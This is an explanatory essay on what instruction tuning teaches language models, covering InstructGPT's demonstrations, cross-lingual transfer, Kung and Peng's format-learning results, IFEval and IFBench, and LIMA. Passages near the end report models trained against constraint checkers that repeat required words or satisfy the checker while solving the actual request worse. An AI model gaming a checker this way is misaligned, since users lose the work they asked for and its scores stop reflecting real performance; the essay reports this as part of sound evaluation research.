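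Suppose a held-out request has ten equally good answers, and the contractor happened to write one of them at random. After one pass, the model gives each good answer a probability of 6% and spreads the remaining 40% over bad ones. The loss is −log 0.06, or about 2.81. After 16 passes, the model gives one favourite good answer 77%, each of the other nine 2%, and all the bad ones together 5%. If the contractor wrote the favourite, the loss is 0.26, and otherwise it is 3.91. The average is

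0.1 × 0.26 + 0.9 × 3.91 ≈ 3.55

The loss has risen by about a quarter, but the chance of a good answer has increased from 60% to 95%. These numbers are invented, and the real cause may be different. The example shows only that a model can become overconfident about wording while getting better at the task.

The finding is evidence against the stored-answers reading, because a model that only stored its demonstrations more firmly with each pass would not be expected to improve on other requests. But it fits the learned-format reading well. If some early answers rambled or missed the point of the request, more practice at answering briefly and stopping could have raised the ratings without any new ability.

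### The demonstrations without reinforcement learning

The best evidence on the demonstrations themselves comes from the SFT model, which Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned only on demonstrations and used as their baseline. The contractors rated GPT-3 lowest, GPT-3 prompted with worked examples higher, the SFT model higher still, and the models trained with reinforcement learning highest. So the demonstrations alone improved GPT-3's responses more than the best prompt the researchers had found.

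The remaining gap between the SFT model and InstructGPT isn't purely the effect of reinforcement learning, because InstructGPT started from a separate supervised model, trained for only two passes through the demonstrations with some pretraining text mixed in.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two other collections of instruction data, FLAN and T0. Both consist of public datasets for tasks such as classification and question answering, rewritten as instructions, and come from research on whether tuned models improve on tasks kept out of training. The team used about a million examples from each collection and chose the version with the highest reward-model score. Both chosen versions had trained on 896,000 examples, about 70 times the number of contractor demonstrations, and more than four times as many even if each demonstration is counted 16 times.

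On customers' prompts, the T0 and FLAN models beat plain GPT-3 and roughly matched GPT-3 with the worked examples, but they lost to the SFT model. Contractors preferred the T0 model's answer to the SFT model's only 26.8% of the time, and the FLAN model's 29.8% of the time. This is a bigger gap than the paper's phrase "slightly worse" suggests. InstructGPT won 73.4% of its comparisons with the same SFT model.

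Ouyang and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the requests. Researchers choose public datasets partly because a program can grade the answers, so classification and question answering dominate. Those tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while generating text and brainstorming made up about 57%. Ouyang and colleagues add that public datasets rarely contain the wide range of inputs real users would send.

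Variety is a plausible explanation, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the training requests' resemblance to the test requests. The demonstrations included some customers' requests and others that contractors had modelled on customers' stated plans, and the test also used customers' requests. The contractors who wrote the demonstrations came from the same team that judged the answers. A million examples with mostly short, gradable answers may have taught GPT-3 to reply in a few words even when a customer wanted a story. In that case, it would have understood the request but answered in the wrong format. A fair test of variety would need requests that resembled neither set of training examples.

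One measurement in the paper's appendix is less favourable to the demonstrations. The researchers gave each model the beginnings of 5,000 sentences and told it to finish them politely in one condition and in "maximally biased and offensive language" in the other. An automatic tool then scored the results for toxicity from 0 to 1. A model that follows instructions should produce very different scores in the two conditions.

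| Model (175 billion parameters) | Told to be respectful | Told to be offensive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.233 | 0.285 | 0.052 |
| SFT only | 0.199 | 0.256 | 0.057 |
| InstructGPT | 0.196 | 0.400 | 0.204 |

The instruction made hardly more difference to the SFT model than to GPT-3, but it made about four times as much difference to InstructGPT. The smaller models show the same pattern. If tuning on demonstrations had taught the model to follow any instruction, the SFT model's results should be closer to InstructGPT's.

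The result has other possible explanations. Under 1% of the demonstration requests involved sensitive content, so the model may have learned a polite default that one unusual instruction could not override. In a related test, contractors rated the SFT model's completions the least natural continuations of the sentences, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect it may have written very short or degenerate ones. Even so, the effect was small, and this is one of the few places where the paper measures how changing an instruction affects a model without reinforcement learning.

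### Frogs in French and Swedish

The paper's most quoted claim is that InstructGPT can follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although both were very rare in its tuning data. Ouyang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had generalised the notion of following instructions. They did not measure this generalisation, but they show a handful of examples. They chose the prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not select among the model's answers.

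One prompt asks in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more story suggestions in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. When the researchers made nearly the same request in Swedish, GPT-3 again produced more writing prompts, and InstructGPT again wrote a story, but mostly in English, with the Swedish word for "frog" left in a few sentences. The French prompt ends by asking for a story in French, while the Swedish one names no language, a difference the paper doesn't discuss. InstructGPT did what both prompts literally asked, but in Swedish it missed the unstated expectation that the reply would be in the language of the request. The researchers noticed that it often replied in English to requests in other languages.

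The code example is a question about the purpose of a list in a short program. GPT-3 responded with four multiple-choice options. InstructGPT gave an explanation, which the researchers describe as not quite correct.

The contractors probably wrote nothing close to these stories, so the examples are evidence against the model merely repeating stored answers. They are much weaker evidence that the contractors taught it anything new. GPT-3's failed replies were in fluent French and Swedish, so it had plainly learned both languages in pretraining. It also answered the question about the code about half of the time when the researchers tried it repeatedly. By Li and Liu's criterion, the base model was already well able to give that answer, and tuning made it do so more reliably.

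The only relevant measurement in the paper supports the same conclusion. On a standard test of translation from French to English, scored by overlap with reference translations, GPT-3 got 38.9, the SFT model 36.9 and InstructGPT 34.3. With 15 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 still led the SFT model by 39.9 to 35.1. Tuning seems to have made the model slightly worse at French while making it much more likely to respond to a French instruction.

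The DROP benchmark separates ability from default behaviour more clearly. Its questions are about a passage and require some counting or arithmetic. Without worked examples, supervised fine-tuning cut GPT-3's score from 27.5 to 15.8. With worked examples, the model scored 35.3 before tuning and 35.9 after. The tuned model had therefore kept the ability, and the drop came from how it answered by default.

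The French story and the explanation of the code are also hard to credit to the demonstrations, because both came from the model trained with reinforcement learning. Long Ouyang, the paper's first author, discussed the transfer in a talk for Scale AI, which had recruited some of the contractors. Andresen (2022), in *OpenAI's InstructGPT*, reports that none of the contractors were programmers, and that Ouyang suspected the transfer came from the diversity of customers' uses. If he was right, it came mostly from the later stages of training, because customers supplied 11% of the requests in the demonstration set, 80% of those used for the reward model, and all of those used for reinforcement learning.

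### Socks, pumpkins and other failures

Ouyang and colleagues also list simple mistakes that InstructGPT made. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it answered that there was no clear answer, but added that some experts believe socks help the brain out of its altered state. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it wrote that no one could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved before mentioning that the pumpkin might break. It also did worse on requests with several constraints, such as a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, and on constraints that are hard for language models, such as a set number of sentences. Andresen adds yes-or-no questions to the list.

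The researchers suspect that the hedging came from their own instructions, which told contractors to reward humility about what can be known. The reward model would have learned that preference and passed it on. Text-davinci-001, the likely source of Smith's evasive answers, was trained without a reward model, but it could have learned the same preference from the samples that contractors had rated highly.

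The InstructGPT researchers explain the problem with the sock question much as sceptics might. They say that few training prompts contained false premises and that their models "don't generalize well to these examples". They believe that deliberately collecting such examples would greatly reduce the problem.

French requests and questions with false premises were both rare in the tuning data, but the model behaved as contractors wanted only on the French requests. This is possibly because a French request needs the same direct, helpful reply as an English one, while a question about eating socks needs the model to reject the question. A model that had learned to answer everything like a fair-minded expert would do well on the first and badly on the second. The reply about socks is a good example of learned format, since it has the tone of a careful answer but almost none of the judgement.

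Rarity explains InstructGPT's trouble with constraints less well, because about a quarter of the demonstration requests contained at least one explicit constraint. The paper doesn't say how many contained several. The trouble may instead have come from the limits of what GPT-3 could do before this training.

### Later tests of transfer from English

Other researchers have since measured what the frog stories only illustrate, though with other models and other data.

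The closest match is *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models* (2024), in which researchers tuned models on English instructions alone and then prompted them in other languages. The models followed the instructions even when every stage of training had been mainly in English, but only with a large enough set of demonstrations and with training settings chosen with other languages in mind. The main weakness was that answers in languages other than English were less often factually correct. This would be expected if tuning transfers a way of responding across languages but can't supply knowledge that the model has trouble recalling in them.

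*Deep Exploration of Cross-Lingual Zero-Shot Generalization in Instruction Tuning* (2024) used a harder test that changed both the language and the task. Tuning in English improved performance on unseen tasks in Korean, and tuning in Korean did the same for English. Splitting the data by customer, as OpenAI did, can't show this because the training and test sets have different users but can share the same tasks.

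InstructGPT's tendency to reply in English is easy to correct. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reviews 2024 experiments by Shaham and colleagues and by Kew and colleagues. It reports that tuning on two or three languages was enough to make models reply in the language of the request, and that as few as 40 non-English demonstrations brought large benefits. Forty examples are too few to teach a model a new language, but they can show it which language to reply in, which is a matter of format. The benefit for each language depended largely on how well pretraining had covered it.

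English isn't a uniquely good language to tune on, either. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) cites evidence that other widely used languages often transfer better, though it accepts that English-only tuning can produce strong multilingual performance. In *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a model tuned on English instructions for handling hateful content improved on texts in other languages, though the instructions were still in English. The model often translated those texts into English without being asked, which lowered its scores.

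Reinforcement learning gives similar results. For *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), researchers used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train separate models in each of eleven languages, then tested them in all the languages. Much of the improvement carried over, sometimes unexpectedly. For two of the models, training in Bengali helped Chinese more than training in any other foreign language did. Transfer to Swahili and Telugu was weaker, and those languages gained more from their own data. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025), however, found that transfer from English-centred training was unstable and depended on the starting model. Adding the same mathematics problems in other languages improved transfer.

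The weaker results for less common languages could mean that the model has not learned to follow instructions in them, or that it does not understand the languages well enough to make sense of the instructions. *MaXIFE* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later OpenAI model, first with everything in the target language and then with the question and instructions in English. Switching to English made little difference for French and Italian but nearly doubled the score for Kyrgyz. The model could evidently follow many of these instructions when they were in English, so at least part of its failure in Kyrgyz came from its poor understanding of the language.

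## Do tuned models use the instruction? Altered, reworded and unfamiliar instructions

OpenAI tested InstructGPT on requests from new customers, but not necessarily on new kinds of task. Other researchers kept whole tasks out of training. Their tuned models did much better on these unseen tasks than untuned ones, and many people concluded that tuning had taught the models to follow instructions. In 2023, two researchers found that a model could get most of this improvement by learning which answers were allowed and guessing among them. Guessing no longer explains the results of the strongest models, which in 2026 meet most requirements that a guess would almost never satisfy. But they still do noticeably worse on less familiar kinds of requirement.

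### Training on some tasks and testing on others

FLAN, T0 and the larger Super-NaturalInstructions collection popularised this method. In OpenAI's comparison, the FLAN and T0 data did worse than the contractors' demonstrations. In each project, researchers tuned a model on some of the tasks and tested it on the others. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) lists 38 training tasks and 24 test tasks for FLAN, 39 and 11 for T0, and 756 and 119 for Super-NaturalInstructions.

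An instruction in Super-NaturalInstructions includes worked examples and a definition of the task. In one task, the model reads a short story with two possible middle sentences and must answer 1 or 2 to indicate which sentence makes the story implausible. If the tuning data contained no similar task, the model has no memorized answer to repeat.

In 2022, Tk-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter model tuned on this collection, scored 62.0 on the held-out tasks, while T0 scored 32.3. These are ROUGE-L scores, which run from 0 to 100 and depend on the longest series of words that the model's answer and a reference answer share in the same order.

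T0 scored lower on the unseen tasks partly because it often answered in a form the test didn't accept. Kung and Peng found that on the classification tasks, only about 65% of its answers were permitted labels, and 34% were exactly right. When they restricted its output to the permitted labels, it got 51% right, ahead of a small version of Tk-Instruct, which scored 47% under the same restriction. On tasks that called for free text, where the restriction doesn't apply, T0 stayed well behind.

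### Stripped instructions and wrong examples

The form of an answer can hide a model's ability or exaggerate it. Kung and Peng tuned T5, a 770-million-parameter base model, on altered versions of Super-NaturalInstructions to find out how much tuned models gain from the meaning of their instructions.

In one set of runs, they simplified the task definitions. For classification tasks, they kept only the permitted labels, so the definition of the story task became "Label: 1. Label: 2." For free-text tasks, they removed the definition. They tested each model with the same kind of definition it had trained on. With 10 to 800 training instances per task, the models with simplified definitions did almost as well as the models with full ones. The result was similar on T0's training data, where a three-billion-parameter model scored 61.9 with the original instructions and 60.7 with the simplified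 ones.

The full definitions did help on one task, but the gain doesn't suggest that the models understood them. The task was to say what a marked number in a text refers to, such as a year or someone's age. For 94% of the test items, the right answer was the label "REFERENCE" followed by some words from the text. The full definition mentions that label eight times and each of the other labels at most once. Models trained on full definitions used "REFERENCE" in 55% of their answers, against 4% for models trained on simplified ones, and so earned far more partial credit on ROUGE-L. But neither group got any of the "REFERENCE" items exactly right. Kung and Peng suspect that the repetition made the models more likely to produce the word.

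In another set of runs, the worked example in the prompt had the right form but a wrong answer, though the answers the model was trained to produce were still correct. With up to 50 training instances per task, models trained with wrong examples in their prompts did almost as well as models trained with correct ones. With 200, correct examples gave a slight advantage.

### How far guessing can go

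To find out where the improvement over the untuned model came from, Kung and Peng compared the tuned models with a baseline that picked a permitted label at random. The untuned T5 gave a permitted label on 27% of the classification items and the right one on 12.78%. After tuning on one instance per task, it gave a permitted label on 97% and the right one on 43%, about the same as the random baseline's 42.6%.

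Guessing does so well because most classification tasks have few labels. If a task has k labels, a random guess is right with probability 1/k, however often each label is the correct one. Suppose five-ninths of the tasks have two labels and four-ninths have three. The expected score is then

5/9 × 1/2 + 4/9 × 1/3 ≈ 42.6%

The real mix of tasks is more varied, but this is enough to produce the baseline.

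By the same reasoning, a model that had learned only the permitted labels should score about 42.6% of the share of its answers that are permitted, assuming those answers are spread evenly over easy and hard tasks.

| Model | Permitted answers | Expected score from guessing | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned T5 | 27% | 11.5% | 12.8% |
| Tuned on 1 instance per task | 97% | 41.3% | 43% |
| Tuned on 200 instances per task | at most 100% | at most 42.6% | 52% |

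Tuning on one instance per task more than tripled the score, but the model got no better at choosing between the labels. About 47% of its permitted answers were right before tuning (12.78 out of 27), and about 44% were right afterwards. The score rose because the model gave permitted answers more often, which makes this a very clear case of format learning.

The result with 200 instances is different. A model that knew the answer to a share s of the items and guessed the rest would score s + 0.426(1 − s), which equals 52% when s is about 16%. By this rough measure, the tuned model could answer about one item in six on tasks it had never trained on, and most of its improvement still came from form.

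### What the experiments leave open

Each experiment changed one part of the instruction and left the other intact. Models without a definition still had two worked examples, and models with a wrong example still had the definition. Two examples can be enough to identify a task without an explanation, and Kung and Peng cite earlier research in which people and models worked out tasks this way. The results show that the definition added little to the examples, but not that the models ignored the instruction as a whole.

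Even if a model trained without definitions does as well as one trained with them, the second model may still use its definitions. Similarly, a person who learns a card game by watching may play as well as one who read the rules, but that doesn't mean the second player ignored the rules. To find out whether a tuned model uses its instruction, an experimenter has to alter the instruction after training.

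Kung and Peng trained some models with wrong examples. They then put wrong examples in the prompts of the trained models, and scores fell for every kind of training they had tried. The biggest losses were on short analogies, such as "soda : can. water : ?", where the answer is "bottle". So the models did use the examples in their prompts, even if they had been trained with wrong ones.

Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a model with seven billion parameters tuned on 52,000 instructions that a program had paired with answers from an OpenAI model. Alpaca had not been trained on Super-NaturalInstructions. When they removed the definitions, its score on free-text tasks fell by 9.6 ROUGE-L points, from 44.4 to 34.8. Its score on classification tasks fell by only 3.4 points, from 45.1% to 41.7%, but it had started only about two points above random guessing, so there was little room for a larger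 drop. The free-text result is therefore more informative, and it shows that Alpaca used the definitions.

Alpaca is also more like a model tuned on contractors' data. Kung and Peng distinguish models tuned on a fixed list of tasks, such as FLAN and T0, from models tuned on varied requests without clear task boundaries, such as InstructGPT and Alpaca. They say the two kinds behave very differently, and their main findings concern the first kind. They tested no model larger than seven billion parameters and none trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences. They also note that base models may already understand instructions to some degree.

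### A test that guessing fails

An experimenter can separate format learning from use of the instruction by changing only the instruction and keeping the input and the permitted answers the same. Suppose the model reads a film review and has to answer yes or no to either "Did the reviewer like the film?" or "Does the review name an actor?" The experimenter keeps only the reviews for which the two questions have different right answers, and asks the model both questions about each one. The table shows how three imaginary models would score.

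| Model | Single answers right | Both answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same answer to both questions | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses each time | 50% | 25% |
| Uses the question and is 90% accurate | 90% | 81% |

All three have been given the yes-or-no answer format, so format can't explain a difference between them. The right-hand column is more useful because a model that always judges whether the review is favourable gets no credit there. OpenAI's test with polite and offensive instructions had a similar design, and changing the instruction had little effect on the model tuned only on demonstrations.

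Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, ran a similar test on Flan-T5, a T5 model tuned on a later version of the FLAN data. They gave the 11-billion-parameter version an instruction from its training set that described a completely different task but called for the same form of answer. On average over seven datasets, the model did better with this wrong instruction than with correct instructions in a new wording. A model that was following its instructions should have done badly when told to do the wrong task. The items may have made the real task fairly obvious, but if so, the model's answers depended more on the items and a familiar prompt than on the meaning of the instruction.

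### Rewording the instruction

The main experiment by Sun and colleagues was less extreme. They recruited 36 graduate students in language processing to write new instructions for the tasks in two large benchmarks, then compared the models' results on these instructions with their results on instructions seen in training.

| Model | Familiar wording | New wording | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 57.3% | 54.2% | 3.1 |
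| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 61.4% | 59.2% | 2.2 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 52.6% | 49.8% | 2.8 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1% | 38.5% | 5.6 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1% | 43.9% | 5.2 |

The paper's introduction gives a drop of 6.9 points for the largest Flan-T5, but its detailed results, shown here, give 2.2. A model that depended on the exact wording would have lost much more. On MMLU, a set of four-option questions about academic and professional subjects, the same model fell only from 53.2% to 52.7%. Random guessing would score 25%.

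Some losses were much larger than the averages. On tasks with several categories, the smaller Alpaca model fell from 32.1% to 16.4%. Results also varied much more among the new wordings than among the familiar ones, so a user's choice of words could matter a lot. Sun and colleagues found that the new instructions for MMLU produced internal states close to those for familiar instructions, which may be why the drop on MMLU was so small. The gap between familiar and new wordings didn't shrink as Flan-T5 grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, though Sun and colleagues thought much larger models might do better.

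More recent rewording tests mostly build on IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou and colleagues released in 2023. Each of its 541 prompts combines a request with one to three constraints that a short program can check, such as writing at least 400 words. Researchers often call these "format constraints", but a model that has only learned a default format will fail many of them because the required format changes from one prompt to the next. Some constraints are easy to meet by accident, though, since a model that tends to give long answers will often write 400 words without being asked.

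Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, expanded each IFEval prompt into a set of ten related ones. They reworded some, added a harmless extra constraint to others, and changed a number or the surrounding task in the rest. A model passes a set only if it gets all ten right. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 95.9% on IFEval but about 78% on this stricter measure, a relative drop of 18.3%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, had a relative drop of 54.7%.

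GPT-5's score could have dropped by 18.3% even if the new prompts were no harder for it than the old ones. If a model has a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt and its failures are independent, it will pass all ten only about 66% of the time (0.959¹⁰), and GPT-5 did better than that. To measure the effect of wording itself, one would have to compare the result with ten runs of the original prompt.

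A smaller experiment in the same paper is harder to dismiss. Dong and colleagues varied the requested length in 48 prompts and found that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, could pass many prompts that said "at most 600" words and then fail when the limit was raised to 610. Any answer that meets the first limit also meets the second, so the model could write an acceptable answer but did not do so reliably.

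### Unfamiliar constraints

Rewording an instruction does not make its constraint new to the model. IFEval has only 25 types of constraint, and they have been public since 2023. Several companies generated training data to improve performance on them, and Nvidia's report on Nemotron-4 340B describes combining artificial requests with constraints from IFEval's list. A high score could therefore mean only that a model had trained on those 25 types.

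*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test this. It adds 58 new types of constraint to 300 previously unreleased requests from real users' conversations. One constraint requires the response to contain two statements for every question, and others involve counting, copying or word order. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had overfitted to the constraints in IFEval.

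The number of constraints doesn't explain the lower scores. IFBench prompts contain fewer constraints on average than IFEval prompts, 1.1 compared with 1.5, based on the counts in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026). But the new constraints may be harder. Pyatkin and colleagues chose many of them to be challenging, and keeping two statements for every question, for example, is difficult even with practice. The lower scores alone therefore can't show how much of the loss comes from the constraints being new.

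A cleaner design would randomly divide the constraints into two sets, train one model on the first and another on the second, and test both on all the constraints. The sets would be about equally hard, so any advantage a model had on the set it practised would come from familiarity. Pyatkin and colleagues ran several experiments that come close to this, using reinforcement learning with a program checking the answers.

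In one experiment, researchers left one category of constraints out of training and tested the model on IFEval. The model did almost as well without training on constraints about upper and lower case, or about layout, but leaving out length or keyword constraints hurt it most. In another experiment, they trained the model on different numbers from those in the test, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20. This model did worse than one trained on the test's range, but training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked as well or better. The model had evidently learned something that carried over to other constraints, but it was less general than an understanding of "at most N sentences" should be.

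Their main training run also supports transfer. They started with a version of Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters from Ai2, the research institute behind IFBench. They trained it on the IFEval constraints and on another 29 types, called IFTrain, none of which appear in IFBench. The model's IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2%, and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. In *VerIF* (2025), a model trained on only five broad kinds of constraint similarly improved on most of the types in IFEval. But those five kinds included length, keywords and format, so many of the IFEval constraints would have been quite familiar.

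Some of these gains came with worse answers to the request itself. In one example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt asked how a flower shop should set its price, and also required certain words and a minimum length. The trained model kept repeating the required words and never solved the problem. The Tülu model's score on a general test of chat answers fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Adding a reward for overall quality raised that score to 31.6, but the resulting model reached only 30% on IFBench. Passing a constraint checker is therefore weaker evidence of following an instruction than it first seems, much as a correct label was in the 2023 experiments.

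Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, found further limits to the transfer. Training on IFTrain hardly improved performance on their own benchmark, where a model must write a document that meets different constraints in different sections. The training also often led models to satisfy the checker while doing the task itself worse.

### The two benchmarks in 2026

The gap between IFEval and IFBench scores is much smaller for newer models. The table compares Tülu's scores from Pyatkin and colleagues and GPT-4.1's scores from *STAIF* (2026) with later results that Alibaba's Qwen team published for its own and other companies' models. The three sources may have scored answers differently, so comparisons between rows are approximate.

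| Model | IFEval | IFBench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 72.8 | 20.7 | 52.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B, finished model | 82.4 | 28.9 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.8 | 38.7 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.8 | 51.7 | 36.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.9 | 58.0 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 70.4 | 23.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.8 | 75.4 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.6 | 76.5 | 16.1 |

IFEval scores no longer predict IFBench scores well. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B score the same on IFEval but are 13 points apart on IFBench. The highest IFBench score has continued to rise. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a page of independent test results, listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%.

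The gap may have shrunk because developers practised for IFBench, as they did for IFEval, rather than because transfer improved. The IFBench constraints have been public since July 2025, along with training material meant to help with them. Differences between companies' results make this explanation plausible. In May 2026, Ai2 reported that scores clustered sharply by model family. Grok models led with over 80%, while several recent Claude models scored between 54% and 59%, including Claude Opus 4.7, which was near the top of an index of overall ability. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that instruction following of this kind rarely improves as a by-product of training for coding or tool use. If he is right, the highest-scoring models probably had training aimed at such constraints. This evidence doesn't show that any developer trained on the IFBench constraints themselves.

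Models still often fail when the same constraints are arranged in new ways. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) spread up to three constraints, drawn from 54 of the 58 types, over a conversation of four to ten user turns. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in 48.4% of the tasks. Ai2 had listed a preview version of it at 77.1% on IFBench. Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 76.5% on IFBench according to Qwen, met every constraint in 22.3% of the tasks, or 37.6% when it could reason before answering.

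These tasks are harder in some respects, with 1.7 constraints each on average and a more even mix of constraint types. All of them can be solved, since Xu and colleagues kept only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once in eight attempts. Models struggled to meet several constraints at once, and most passed about a third as often with three constraints as with one. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the problem, because conversation length made no detectable difference and models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones.

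### Whether the 2023 finding still holds

Guessing within a familiar format can't explain how the strongest current models behave. The best evidence is the benchmark from Goldstein and colleagues, because its constraints apply to particular sections. A prompt may ask for an article about the ice hockey world championships with a history section that is in German and uses the word "tournament" at least three times, while other sections have their own requirements. A model that had only learned what a good article looks like would be unlikely to write just that section in German.

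When a prompt included an outline with constraints for each section, GPT-5.5 earned 96% of the available credit on average, and at least 91% with the densest constraints. Documents could earn partial credit, so 96% isn't the share that were flawless. Another model graded some of the requirements, and its judgements matched people's only moderately well. Still, the score would be hard to reach without using the instructions. The much smaller GPT-5 nano averaged 59%, and fell to 47% with the densest constraints.

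The strong models did worse when the constraints applied to the whole document and came without an outline. GPT-5.5 scored only 71% on these prompts, though they contained far fewer constraints. How well a model uses detailed instructions can therefore depend on how they are arranged, which one wouldn't expect if this were a single general skill.

Kung and Peng's finding still describes small models tuned on few examples well, and it is a good reason to compare any classification score with random guessing. It is harder to say whether the finding was ever true of models tuned on contractors' answers, because only the developer of a commercial model could repeat the training experiment on it, by tuning it again with the meaning removed from its instructions.

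The 2026 scores don't settle what contractors contributed either, because they come from finished models that have usually had a great deal of reinforcement learning. The most relevant row in the table is the Tülu model with supervised fine-tuning only, which scored 72.8% on IFEval and 20.7% on IFBench. But its developers had generated practice data for instruction following, so people did not write all of its demonstrations. Pyatkin and colleagues also had no scores for base models, because a base model has no template that separates a request from an answer. Without such a score, the 20.7% could be mostly transfer from the demonstrations or mostly an ability the base model already had.

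## LIMA and the claim that tuning teaches only style

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), a team based mostly at Meta, argued that a base model can already do nearly everything instruction tuning seems to teach it, and that tuning mostly teaches it how to present what it learned in pretraining. They tuned a model on only 1,000 examples, and judges often liked its answers at least as much as those of leading chatbots. (This is a different Zhou from the one behind IFEval.) Later work largely supports the claim for the style of a chatbot's answers, but much less for mathematics, where scores keep rising with thousands of further examples.

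### A thousand long examples

LIMA is a version of LLaMA, Meta's base model with 65 billion parameters, that Zhou and colleagues trained with supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning. Hardly any of the data came from contractors. They took 400 questions with their answers from Stack Exchange, a network of forums, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, and 150 stories from a Reddit group for fiction. They adapted 50 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted the requests to vary and the answers to sound alike, so they kept only popular Stack Exchange answers of a certain length and threw out any in the first person. In the answers they wrote themselves, they often acknowledged the question before answering it.

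LIMA has only a thousand examples, but its answers are long, so it had about as much text to imitate as InstructGPT, whose demonstrations covered more than twelve times as many requests. The wikiHow articles average 1,811 tokens each. Multiplying the average lengths by the number of examples gives about 685,000 tokens of answers in LIMA, compared with about 620,000 in InstructGPT's demonstrations. The comparison is rough because the two models split text into tokens differently.

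LIMA's data may have worked partly because its answers were long. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) picked the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from standard datasets. Models tuned on these examples consistently beat models tuned on LIMA's hand-picked set. However, the judges were other language models, which may favour long answers.

### Why "equal or preferred" flatters LIMA

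Zhou and colleagues compared LIMA with five other models on 300 requests, 230 of them written by members of the team. Crowd workers saw LIMA's answer and another model's, and chose the better one or said that neither was significantly better. LIMA's answer was preferred or tied in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003 (text-davinci-003), the OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning.

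*MetaAI*, a critical post on LessWrong, separates the wins from the ties. The last two columns of the table show each side's wins plus ties.

| Opponent | LIMA better | Neither | Opponent better | LIMA equal or preferred | Opponent equal or preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% | 82% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% | 76% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% | 67% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% | 56% |
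| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% | 47% |

When judges call a tie in a quarter of cases, two evenly matched models both score 62.5% on "equal or preferred". Bard therefore won more often than LIMA, even though LIMA scored 58% against it on this measure. The LessWrong post also estimates the results if the judges had always had to choose, assuming that their preferences follow a bell curve and that they call a tie near the middle. LIMA would then win 29% of the time against GPT-4, 45% against Bard and 54% against DaVinci003.

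Most of these comparisons also mix the effect of tuning with that of pretraining, because the models LIMA was compared with started from other base models. The exception is Alpaca 65B, which Zhou and colleagues made by tuning the same LLaMA model on Alpaca's 52,000 machine-written examples. LIMA beat it twice as often as it lost, so a few good examples can beat many worse ones. To show that more good examples would add nothing, the team would have had to tune the same model on, say, 50,000 examples as good as LIMA's.

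LIMA includes a smaller experiment on the effect of data quantity, in which a LLaMA model with seven billion parameters was tuned on increasing amounts of filtered Stack Exchange data. ChatGPT rated the helpfulness of the model's answers from 1 to 6. The ratings stayed flat even with 16 times as much data, but more careful filtering raised them by half a point. This is the paper's best evidence that quantity matters little, at least for helpfulness as ChatGPT grades it.

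### Two claims in one hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explain their results with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, their word for tuning a model to suit its users, then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A subdistribution is one slice of the text that a base model could produce, such as helpful replies as opposed to exam papers or advertisements. They add that, if the hypothesis is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune the model.

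The claim that tuning teaches only style is separate from the claim that a little data is enough. Evidence for the second is weak evidence for the first, because a few examples can teach more than style. For example, the rule that green does not count as a colour fits in one sentence, and it changes which answers are right. A model might also need a lot of data to learn style alone, if the right style varies from one situation to another.

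Like elicitation in general, the hypothesis doesn't fully support either side of the dispute over contractors' data. If it is true, demonstrations add almost no ability, but a thousand of them could still change how a model responds to requests that nobody demonstrated. A demonstration about omelettes could improve an answer about tax by making the model favour helpful replies over the other kinds of text it can produce, without teaching it anything about tax. Gwern's selection argument is much the same. The hypothesis would also help explain why models tuned on answers without any questions can still follow instructions.

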